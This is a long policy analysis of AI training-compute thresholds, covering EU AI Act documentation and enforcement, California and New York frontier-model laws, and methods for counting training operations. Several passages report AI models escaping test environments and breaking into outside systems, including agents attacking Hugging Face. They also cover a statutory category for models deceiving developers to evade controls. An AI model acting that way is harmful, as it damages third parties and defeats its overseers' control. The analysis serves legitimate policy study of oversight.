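Article 53 requires providers to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and supply it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which include a general description of the model with its architecture and number of parameters, as Prighter's *Annex XI* shows. Providers must also describe the training process and data, and report the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of systemic-risk models must add their evaluation methods and results, and a description of any adversarial testing.

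If a provider doesn't know a model's energy consumption, Annex XI lets it estimate the figure from the compute. This is reasonable for a company that rents its chips and doesn't get the electricity bill. But an energy figure estimated this way can't be used to check the declared compute, so a regulator comparing the two would first need to know whether anyone measured the energy separately.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the file as something to provide to the AI Office only on request, so an official may never read it, even if the provider completes it truthfully. The public does not see it. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information under Article 53, which need not include compute.

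Even so, the file partly makes up for the main weakness of the notification. A developer that estimates its model's training compute at 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP must still record that figure if it sells the model in the EU, and the AI Office can request it and question how the developer calculated it. Under the American proposal, a developer just below the threshold did not have to record anything.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce a technical file for the authorities if the model poses no systemic risk and its licence and published information meet the Act's conditions. A company that releases the weights of such a model and estimates its training compute at 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP does not have to send a notification or produce the file. It still has to publish a summary of its training data, which need not state the compute. Anyone can work out the number of parameters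 from the weights, but not the number of tokens used in training.

#### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can voluntarily use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission received it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission and the member states have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. The code's transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which turns Annex XI into a set of fields and marks who may see each one.

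The AI Office's version of the form includes the training compute to two significant figures and the method used to calculate it. National authorities get only the order of magnitude, so they would see "10^25" for models on either side of the threshold. The AI Office also gets the training time in calendar days and the number of chip-days for each type of chip, each to one significant figure. The form also has fields for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and how it was measured.

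Reporting chip-days as well as FLOP allows a rough check of the declared compute. Suppose a provider declares 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and 300,000 H100-days. Those chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations at peak speed, which implies a utilisation of 39%. A declared figure that implied 5% or 95% would call for an explanation. But because the provider rounds the chip-days, the true number could be between 250,000 and 350,000, and the implied utilisation between 33% and 46%, which is too wide a range to tell 0.9 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^25.

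Companies that sign the Code commit to keeping earlier versions of this documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. The commitment covers the completed form but not the training logs from which the provider took the numbers.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission can start by sending a provider a written request. According to its *Article 91* page, it can ask for the documentation the Act requires "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

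If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting the board of member-state representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, whether or not the answers are sufficient. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through programming interfaces or other technical means. Such an evaluation mainly tests what the model can do.

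Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, this access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The list is not exhaustive. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

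The Commission can also require a provider to reduce risks, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the law.

Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, providers can also be fined for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, failing to comply with a request, or denying access for an evaluation. The Commission must show intent or negligence. A provider whose careful estimate later proved wrong should therefore be safe, but one that chose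 its method to stay below the threshold would have a weaker defence.

#### Whether these powers reach training logs

None of these provisions mentions the logs of a training run. The implementing regulation mentions logging only in letting the Commission require a provider to disable logging of the Commission's own testing.

Even so, Article 91 is probably broad enough to cover records of steps, tokens and chip use. Whether a developer should have notified its model is a question of compliance, and these records are clearly relevant if the developer's compute figure is in doubt. The Commission would have to show that it needs them, which would be easier for a model declared at 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP than for one declared at 10^23.

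Article 92 is a less certain basis for obtaining logs. It provides access to the model, and the implementing regulation refers to "elements" of the model that are necessary for the evaluation. A log describes how the model was made and is arguably not part of it. But engineers who trained the model could normally read its logs, and the regulation allows access at the level of employees. A provider that refused access to its logs would have an arguable case, which the Court of Justice would have to settle.

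A more practical difficulty is that a developer may delete the logs during routine storage management while the Commission can still impose a fine. The technical file must contain the compute figure, but neither Article 53 nor Annex XI expressly requires a provider to keep the records behind it. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Each information request restarts that period, up to ten years in total unless court proceedings extend it.

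Unlike the Defense Production Act, Articles 91 to 93 also contain no provision for inspecting a provider's premises. The European Commission would normally receive copies that the provider had selected, and would have to judge whether they were genuine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In May 2026, before its powers applied, the Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI had volunteered access to a cybersecurity model, but the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without agreeing on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

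The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. That is probably the date of the announcement, since it was a Saturday and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

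On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than thirty companies had received requests for information but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties. None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute, though Mätzler says the requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

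OpenAI and Anthropic were among those asked for information, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported in October. Models from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. On 6 November the AI Office also asked them how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and which incidents had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the AI Office was still analysing the companies' first answers and could open investigations later.

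Her remark is relevant to compute declarations too. A break-in has a victim who may go to the press, but nobody outside the company is likely to notice that a developer has understated its training compute. The Commission has opened other channels that might help, including a whistleblower tool and a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise, the Commission is also building secure environments in which to test models itself.

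#### The list of notified models

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Researchers could then compare the notified models with Epoch AI's estimates and ask about any missing from the list.

The Commission's pages don't confirm that it has published a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A May 2026 version of its page on the obligations of general-purpose model providers gives a contact address for notifications but no list, and its page on Article 52 links to none. Providers may still have notified the Commission, and it may have designated models, but outsiders cannot tell from these pages which developers have declared that they passed 10^25 FLOP.

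### The review of the 10^25 threshold

The same European Commission page described the threshold as "currently under review", without giving a date or an alternative figure. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. Its Joint Research Centre (JRC) had already gathered outside experts to advise on classification, and one of their six reports, listed by the JRC (2025), deals with compute thresholds.

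*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and several EU governments have called for the threshold to be updated. It reflects the technology of 2023, and tens of models were likely to pass it within months. The case for raising it is that the systemic-risk class should contain the most advanced models, as the Act's definition says, and that the AI Office cannot examine dozens of models as closely as a few. Raising it to 10^26 would also match the American threshold, so a developer could apply one test if both sides counted the same operations.

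In April the Commission had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi describes a tension between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules. A company that has planned its compliance around 10^25 has some interest in keeping that figure, although one that would drop out of the class would be unlikely to object to a change.

The Act itself gives a stronger reason for caution, because it lists better algorithms as one ground for adjusting the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same number of operations, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today may be more dangerous than GPT-4 was. This argues for keeping or even lowering the threshold if its purpose is to catch every model above a certain level of danger, but for raising it if the purpose is to catch the most capable models. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the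 second purpose, but the duties on biological weapons and cyberattacks make more sense under the first, because a dangerous model is still dangerous after a better one appears.

The rebuttal procedure is an alternative to raising the threshold. A provider whose model has passed 10^25 FLOP but lags far behind the leading models can already ask the Commission to release it from the stricter duties. The Commission sees the compute figure and the benchmark results before it decides. The procedure takes time on both sides and might become unworkable with a hundred models a year, but it seems manageable with a few dozen. It would also give the AI Office information that it would lose under a higher threshold.

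Raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP would reduce compute documentation most for open-source models. A commercial provider whose model dropped out of the systemic-risk class would still have to keep a technical file with its compute figure. A provider with a qualifying open-source licence would regain its exemption, so it could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and have no duty under Article 53 to record the total for the authorities.

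## US state laws: developers decide whether a model passes 10^26

Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three and describes them all as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

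In California and New York, a developer's duties depend on whether it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer calculates that total itself. California never asks for the figure, and New York doesn't seem to either.

### Who the laws cover

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. New York uses the same threshold and counts the same stages, according to National Law Review.

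Both laws add the training stages together, as the federal FRONTIER Act would, so it doesn't matter whether they form one run or two. But the definition doesn't mention compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts. Suppose a developer uses 0.7 × 10^26 operations for pretraining, 0.25 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, and 0.1 × 10^26 to generate training examples with another model. The EU would count 1.05 × 10^26 operations. The total is 0.95 × 10^26 on a literal reading of SB 53, so the model isn't a frontier model under that law.

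The duties apply to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to do so. A company that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of training, even if it later stops at 0.9 × 10^26. But outsiders can't see what a company intends, and the company doesn't have to tell anyone when it starts training.

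The wording also leaves a gap, similar to the one in the EU rules, when two companies train the same model in turn. If company A trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and company B adds 0.4 × 10^26, the finished model arguably meets the definition of a frontier model, but neither company appears to be a frontier developer because neither has itself used 10^26 operations on it.

Both states add a revenue test for the heavier duties. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. In July 2025, a California Assembly committee analysis proposed adding a revenue test to SB 53, with a threshold of $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September the sponsors had raised the threshold to answer the bill's opponents, and in the same round of changes they dropped a requirement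 for independent audits from 2030, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly (2025).

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $125 million, which a start-up can raise from investors before it has sold anything. Such a company would be a frontier developer but not a large one, however capable its model is.

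### What developers publish and file

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration | none | large developers, by 1 January 2027 |
| Report when releasing a frontier model | all frontier developers | all frontier developers |
| Public safety framework | large developers | large developers |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | large developers, normally every three months | large developers, within 30 days of each quarter's end |
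| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |

The California release report doesn't include training compute, even for large developers. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. A large developer also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework.

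In the framework, a large developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, which it chooses itself, but it doesn't have to explain how it counts operations.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally. The office must limit access to staff who need to know. These summaries are the closest California comes to learning about models that a company never releases, but they need not include a model's size.

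New York goes further by making large developers register through a portal run by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and submit a disclosure statement. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. A developer that fails to file, or files false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, about 0.3% of the rental cost of one 10^26-operation run. For more serious failures, such as not publishing a required document, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

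None of the New York filings that National Law Review describes includes a compute figure. The publication advises companies to write a "coverage memorandum" recording how they classified each model and what computing assumptions they made. This is good advice, and a regulator who doubted a company's classification would want to read the memorandum first. But it is a lawyer's recommendation for companies' own protection, and they can choose not to write one.

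### When a developer decides it is not covered

A developer that calculates that it used 0.95 × 10^26 operations to train its largest model has no duties under the California law. It does not have to publish a release report, send summaries or keep a record of the calculation for the state. In the EU, the same developer would have had to notify the Commission long before, because that figure is more than nine times the European threshold.

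A developer can also be covered for some of its models and not others, which is probably more common. SB 53 attaches most duties to the frontier model rather than to the company. A large developer with one model at 3 × 10^26 operations and another at 0.9 × 10^26 must publish a release report only for the first. If the second is involved in a critical safety incident, the statute encourages but doesn't require the developer to report it.

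The large laboratories publish reports, often called system cards, for most of their models, and SB 53 accepts a system card as a release report if it contains the required items. A reader can't tell from a system card whether the company published it because the model passed 10^26 or because it always publishes one. Because much of the information is published anyway, less harm results today if a company wrongly decides that a model is below 10^26. The harm would be greater if a company under commercial pressure decided to publish less, because it could use its own calculation to justify that decision.

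SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from materially misleading people about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they handle those risks. It also prohibits large frontier developers from misrepresenting how far they follow their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The prohibition doesn't mention training compute, so a false claim that a model falls below 10^26 would violate it only if a court accepted that the claim was about risk. A developer that wrongly failed to publish a release report would still have broken the law, but the Attorney General would have to prove that the model's training compute exceeded 10^26.

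Employees are the most likely source of a tip. SB 53 protects staff of frontier developers who report certain dangers or violations, and engineers who worked on a run will often know roughly how large it was. But whether the employer is a frontier developer depends on the same compute calculation. An employee who wrongly believes that a model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations may therefore not be protected by SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists New York's RAISE Act as one of the few frameworks without whistleblower protection.

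#### Whether auditors would check the figure

Illinois's law provides for audits, which California dropped. Auditors under this type of law usually assume that the company is covered and compare its conduct with its published safety framework. As with the federal FRONTIER Act, a company that has classified all its models as too small wouldn't hire an auditor. An auditor at a company that acknowledges one frontier model might notice that another is suspiciously close to the threshold, but only if the audit covered how the company classified its models. The Illinois audits would therefore be unlikely to catch a mistaken compute total unless the state tells auditors to check it.

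California has since enacted two laws about auditors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) describes them briefly. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors who assess models for compliance with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence.

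AB 1405 is more promising than SB 813 for checking compute. Whether a model passes 10^26 is a question of compliance with SB 53, so an auditor on AB 1405's registry could reasonably recalculate the total. But as the announcement describes it, the law regulates auditors and doesn't appear to oblige developers to hire one or to show one the records of a training run. SB 813's organisations would assess what a model can do, which they could do thoroughly without knowing its training compute.

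### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

A statement from Anthropic on 4 December 2026 weakened the argument that the problem is mostly theoretical. The argument was that the leading models were well above 10^26 operations and their developers had no reason to claim otherwise.

That day Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss over time. He was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories agree on limits based on loss. Laboratories rarely share such data, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). At almost the same time, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had taken far less,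 according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

A senior officer of the company made the claim in public, but accounts differ on where it appeared. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese news report, attributes it to Kaplan's article. So does backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But in a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov linked to McCandlish's post on X and quoted its statement that the models under the line included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

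#### What the statement leaves out

McCandlish didn't say how many models "most" covers or which ones they are, and he gave no total for any of them. He also didn't explain how Anthropic had counted. backslashN reports that a follow-up post confirmed that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, which matches the stages that California and New York count. Several other questions affect the total:

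- Does a model built by training an older Claude model further carry the older model's compute?
- Does the total include operations that another model used to generate training data?
- Are attempts that failed and had to start again part of the total?

SB 53's definition doesn't clearly count the compute spent on a larger model when a smaller one learns from its outputs, a method called distillation. If the larger model took more than 10^26 operations, the smaller one could inherit much of its ability while staying below the threshold. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8, one of the 2026 models, partly by distillation. That is a guess, but distillation is common, and any developer could use it this way.

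Nesov also guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and Opus 5.5 had probably used more than 10^26 operations, and that several earlier Opus models had probably used fewer. If he is right, Anthropic is a frontier developer because of its largest models, but SB 53 would not require it to publish a release report for some models that businesses use every day.

His own earlier estimate shows how little outsiders can do to check whether a model passes 10^26 operations. Working carefully from prices and hardware, he had put the initial training of the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26. After McCandlish's post, he considered what would follow if the real figure were a quarter of that, 0.75 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. A regulator without access to the company's records would be in much the same position.

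Part of the difference may come from how operations are counted. Nesov first assumed that Anthropic trained in an 8-bit number format, which lets chips perform more operations per second than the usual 16-bit format. He now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit. The state definitions refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a number format.

#### The same models under EU law

A Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is below the US state threshold but above the EU one. The phrase "considerably less" than 10^26, which backslashN quotes, could easily mean 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25. If Anthropic sells such a model in the EU, it must notify the Commission and estimate the training compute to two significant figures. The Commission may therefore have figures for some models when California, where Anthropic is based, has none.

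An earlier case suggests that this is a realistic possibility. In March 2025 the blogger Simon Willison passed on a note by Ethan Mollick, who had written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had contacted Mollick to say that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (Willison, 2025). At the rental price and 40% utilisation used earlier, $20 million to $50 million pays for between 1.6 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations. That range is above the EU threshold and well below the American one. The calculation is rough because Anthropic didn't say what the cost included or what it paid for its chips.

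In both cases the company volunteered the information, once in a message to Mollick and once in public. Neither statement was a filing or a response to an official's request.

#### What follows for compute thresholds

backslashN read the news as very bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. If a company can train a leading model with less than 10^26 operations, more companies and governments can afford to do so, and a secret project is easier to hide. Another commenter thought that a pause in AI development couldn't last as long as its supporters had assumed.

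Nesov was less alarmed. He thought the threshold's usefulness depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that improved methods from 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. A developer using those methods would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5.0, and more to match its successors. On these assumptions, the threshold still covers models of that level, but only barely.

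A further threefold improvement would put a model as capable as Fable 5.0 at about 3 × 10^25 operations, well below the 10^26 threshold. Nesov's figures are guesses that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because as training methods improve, equally dangerous models need less compute and more of them fall below any fixed threshold.

SB 53's drafters wanted "frontier model" to apply to models at the frontier of AI development, but according to a founder of a leading laboratory, some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 do not meet the definition.

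### Changing the line

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, whether a developer can tell in advance that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the result.

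The present definition does well on the middle two criteria. A developer can calculate its compute before training, and a single number is simple, although deciding which operations to include complicates it. The definition does badly on verification because nobody outside the company can confirm whether a model passes 10^26 without seeing the company's records, as the reaction to McCandlish's post showed.

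#### A lower threshold for large developers

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. In the newsletter *AI #173*, thezvi called the duties in the company's June 2026 policy proposals unambitious but acceptable. The lower threshold would cover most of the models McCandlish described, assuming they took more than 10^25 operations to train. It would also match the EU threshold, so a company selling in both places would already have an estimate of its training compute.

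Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would also make the remaining uncertainty less harmful. At 10^26, an honest disagreement about how to count compute can decide whether a leading model is covered. A leading model would pass 10^25 on any reasonable count, so the doubtful cases would mostly be smaller and cheaper models.

David Sacks objected that a 10^25 cutoff would burden smaller developers. A revenue test mostly addresses this, since companies with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt. The stronger objection is that the lower threshold will also become obsolete. If methods became three times as efficient every year, which is faster than anyone can safely assume, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would delay that by about two years. Developers would also still count their own compute, with no one to check the result.

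#### Triggers based on company size

Another approach is to cover companies by their revenue or AI spending instead of counting operations. The FRONTIER Act does this in part, because its strictest oversight depends on very large revenue and AI spending. Revenue is the easiest trigger to verify, since a tax authority or an accountant can check it. A trigger based on company size could also cover all of a company's models, including those under 10^26 operations, so the company would gain nothing by understating one model's compute.

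In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi wrote that the first analysis he saw of the FRONTIER Act criticized it for letting the regulator move the thresholds and use them against developers who release their models openly. He found the complaint familiar and unpersuasive, because no law can both leave every open model alone, whatever it can do, and protect the public from catastrophic risks. The concern still has some weight when drafting the details of a bill. Lawmakers could address it by writing the figures into the statute and limiting how far an agency may change them, although this would make the figures slower to adjust.

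The more serious weakness of a trigger based on company size is that it misses small companies with dangerous models. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that this may require more legislation. If training a leading model now costs less than most people thought, that day is closer. A revenue test would also cover companies that are large for unrelated reasons, such as a retailer that trains one modest model, unless it were combined with a test of AI spending.

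Requiring companies to pass both tests before the heavier duties apply, as California does now, works poorly for this purpose because each test adds its own gap. A law that covered companies passing *either* test would leave fewer gaps but create more paperwork for companies that pose little risk.

#### Duties on compute providers

CSIS notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, whereas SB 53 and RAISE apply only to developers. A cloud company's rental records could have been a second source of information. They could have helped to catch a customer that falsely claimed to be far below the threshold, though probably not one that falsely claimed to be just below it. They would not have covered developers that own their data centres.

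#### California's report of November 2026

The most far-reaching proposals are in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the California Government Operations Agency prepared with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. It was published on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Turkish agency Anadolu. Governor Gavin Newsom presented the report two days later.

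The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model that threatened imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

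The recommendations in the governor's announcement would leave the 10^26 threshold in place and would not require developers to state their compute, but a verifier present during training would see how large the run was and could tell the regulator if the developer's total looked wrong. This would be the first routine outside check on training compute in any American law. It would cover only companies that have to admit a verifier, and accounts of the proposal differ on which companies those are. The governor's office refers to standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. If the legislature defines major developers by the existing 10^26 test, a company that classifies itself as too small will avoid the verifier as well.

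The governor's announcement links the report to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The description fits the attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although the passage doesn't name it. California's Attorney General is suing OpenAI over the attack, according to Wiblin in the podcast transcript *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

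Such an incident may not be reportable under SB 53 even when the model is well above 10^26 operations. Most of the statute's categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The report's recommendation to expand incident reporting would presumably make more break-ins reportable. But unless the legislature also drops the link to frontier models, a company would still have to report only break-ins involving models that the company itself has determined to be above 10^26 operations.

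The legislature was due to return on 7 December. The recommendations aren't binding, but Wiblin is optimistic about their chances. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, the speaker of the Assembly has called AI safety a top priority, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin expects the main threat to come from the courts rather than from Congress, where he doubts there are enough votes to override the state. He is campaigning for the plan, so his forecast deserves a little caution.

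Wiblin describes a proposal for California to limit recursive self-improvement by capping how much computing power a company may devote to having AI systems do AI research. The state would need much better compute figures than it now has. This computing power is harder to measure than the size of a training run, because a training run is a single large job, while AI research consists of thousands of smaller jobs that share chips with ordinary engineering and customers' requests. To apply the cap, the state would have to decide which jobs count as research by AI systems and find a way to check how the company classifies them.

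## Counting the compute that goes into a declaration

A developer can check whether its model passes 10^25 or 10^26 operations by calculating how many operations the model's design requires, or by multiplying the total time its chips spent on training by their speed. The European Commission describes both methods in its guidelines and lets providers use either, or any other method that is accurate enough. California and New York set a threshold in operations but prescribe no way of counting them.

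For a well-documented model, the arithmetic takes a few minutes. Deciding which operations to include in the total is harder, and the rules differ on this or don't address it.

### Counting operations

Nearly all the work in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass has to find two things at every layer: how much each parameter contributed to the error, and how much of the error to hand back to the layer before. Each of these takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which adds 4 more operations. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling laws, uses the same split. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token:

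compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which matches the figure Meta reports.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out most of the compute used in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context window (the stretch of text it handles at once). These comparisons use no parameters, and the compute they need grows with the length of the window. *ScAn-Bench* includes a term for them. For Llama, this term adds about 8% to the simple formula's per-token estimate at the 8,192-token window that Meta used for most of pretraining, and 134% at 131,072 tokens, the window Meta reached at the end.

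Meta trained on about 800 billion more tokens while it lengthened the context window, and the published total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations seems not to include them. If each of these tokens took as much compute as the longest window requires, adding them, along with the extra 8% on the rest, would bring the total to about 4.6 × 10^25. This is an upper estimate, because Meta lengthened the window in six stages and software can skip some of the comparisons between tokens.

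The European Commission accepts the simple formula for "large" dense models, but its test for "large" appears to contain a mistake. A model passes if its number of parameters is significantly greater than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its window. Llama has 405 billion parameters, and a twelfth of its longest window is about 11,000, so any language model would pass. The Commission probably meant the model's width, the number of values it holds for each token, which is 16,384 for Llama. Using width, Llama passes easily at 8,192 tokens and only barely at 131,072, which agrees with the calculation above. A provider that trains with very long windows should not rely on the test as written.

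In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. A mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture of experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

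The active parameter count is the right one, and *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses it to estimate compute for a range of open models. But the Commission's short formula defines its parameter term as the *total* number, so a provider that applied it to a mixture of experts could declare many times the compute it used. The Commission's more general rule, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, avoids this problem.

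### Counting chip time

The other method multiplies four quantities:

compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips, and at that size each chip performed about 400 trillion operations a second, or 41% of its peak. At that pace, the run's 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take 67 days. But Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch and reported that just over 90% of the time went to useful training. At 90%, the run would take 75 days and use about 29 million H100-hours.

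The chips averaged 36% of peak over those 75 days and 41% during the hours when training was running. The formula takes 36% if the developer counts every hour it held the chips, and 41% if it counts only training hours. Using 41% with all the hours held would overstate this run's compute by about 13%. If a developer's records showed 30.8 million H100-hours for the same work, the utilisation would be 35%.

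Meta's 41% utilisation comes from an operation count, so it is not an independent measurement. Engineers calculate this kind of utilisation by multiplying the operations counted per token by the tokens processed each second, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. A developer that puts it into the chip-time formula therefore gets its own operation count back.

A developer without a measured utilisation figure has to assume one. In its worked examples, the European Commission assumed 50% and a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for the H100. For 29 million H100-hours, those assumptions give 5.2 × 10^25 operations, 37% above the operation count. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap for a much smaller run, in which a Thomson Reuters team further trained an existing open-weight model using about 88,000 NVIDIA B200-hours. The team used measured utilisation to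 estimate the compute at 4.6 × 10^23 operations, 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given.

The measured utilisation must therefore have been around 66%, well above what Meta achieved. The difference may arise because monitoring software often reports how much of the time a chip is busy rather than how close it comes to its peak speed. If so, the lower estimate is more accurate.

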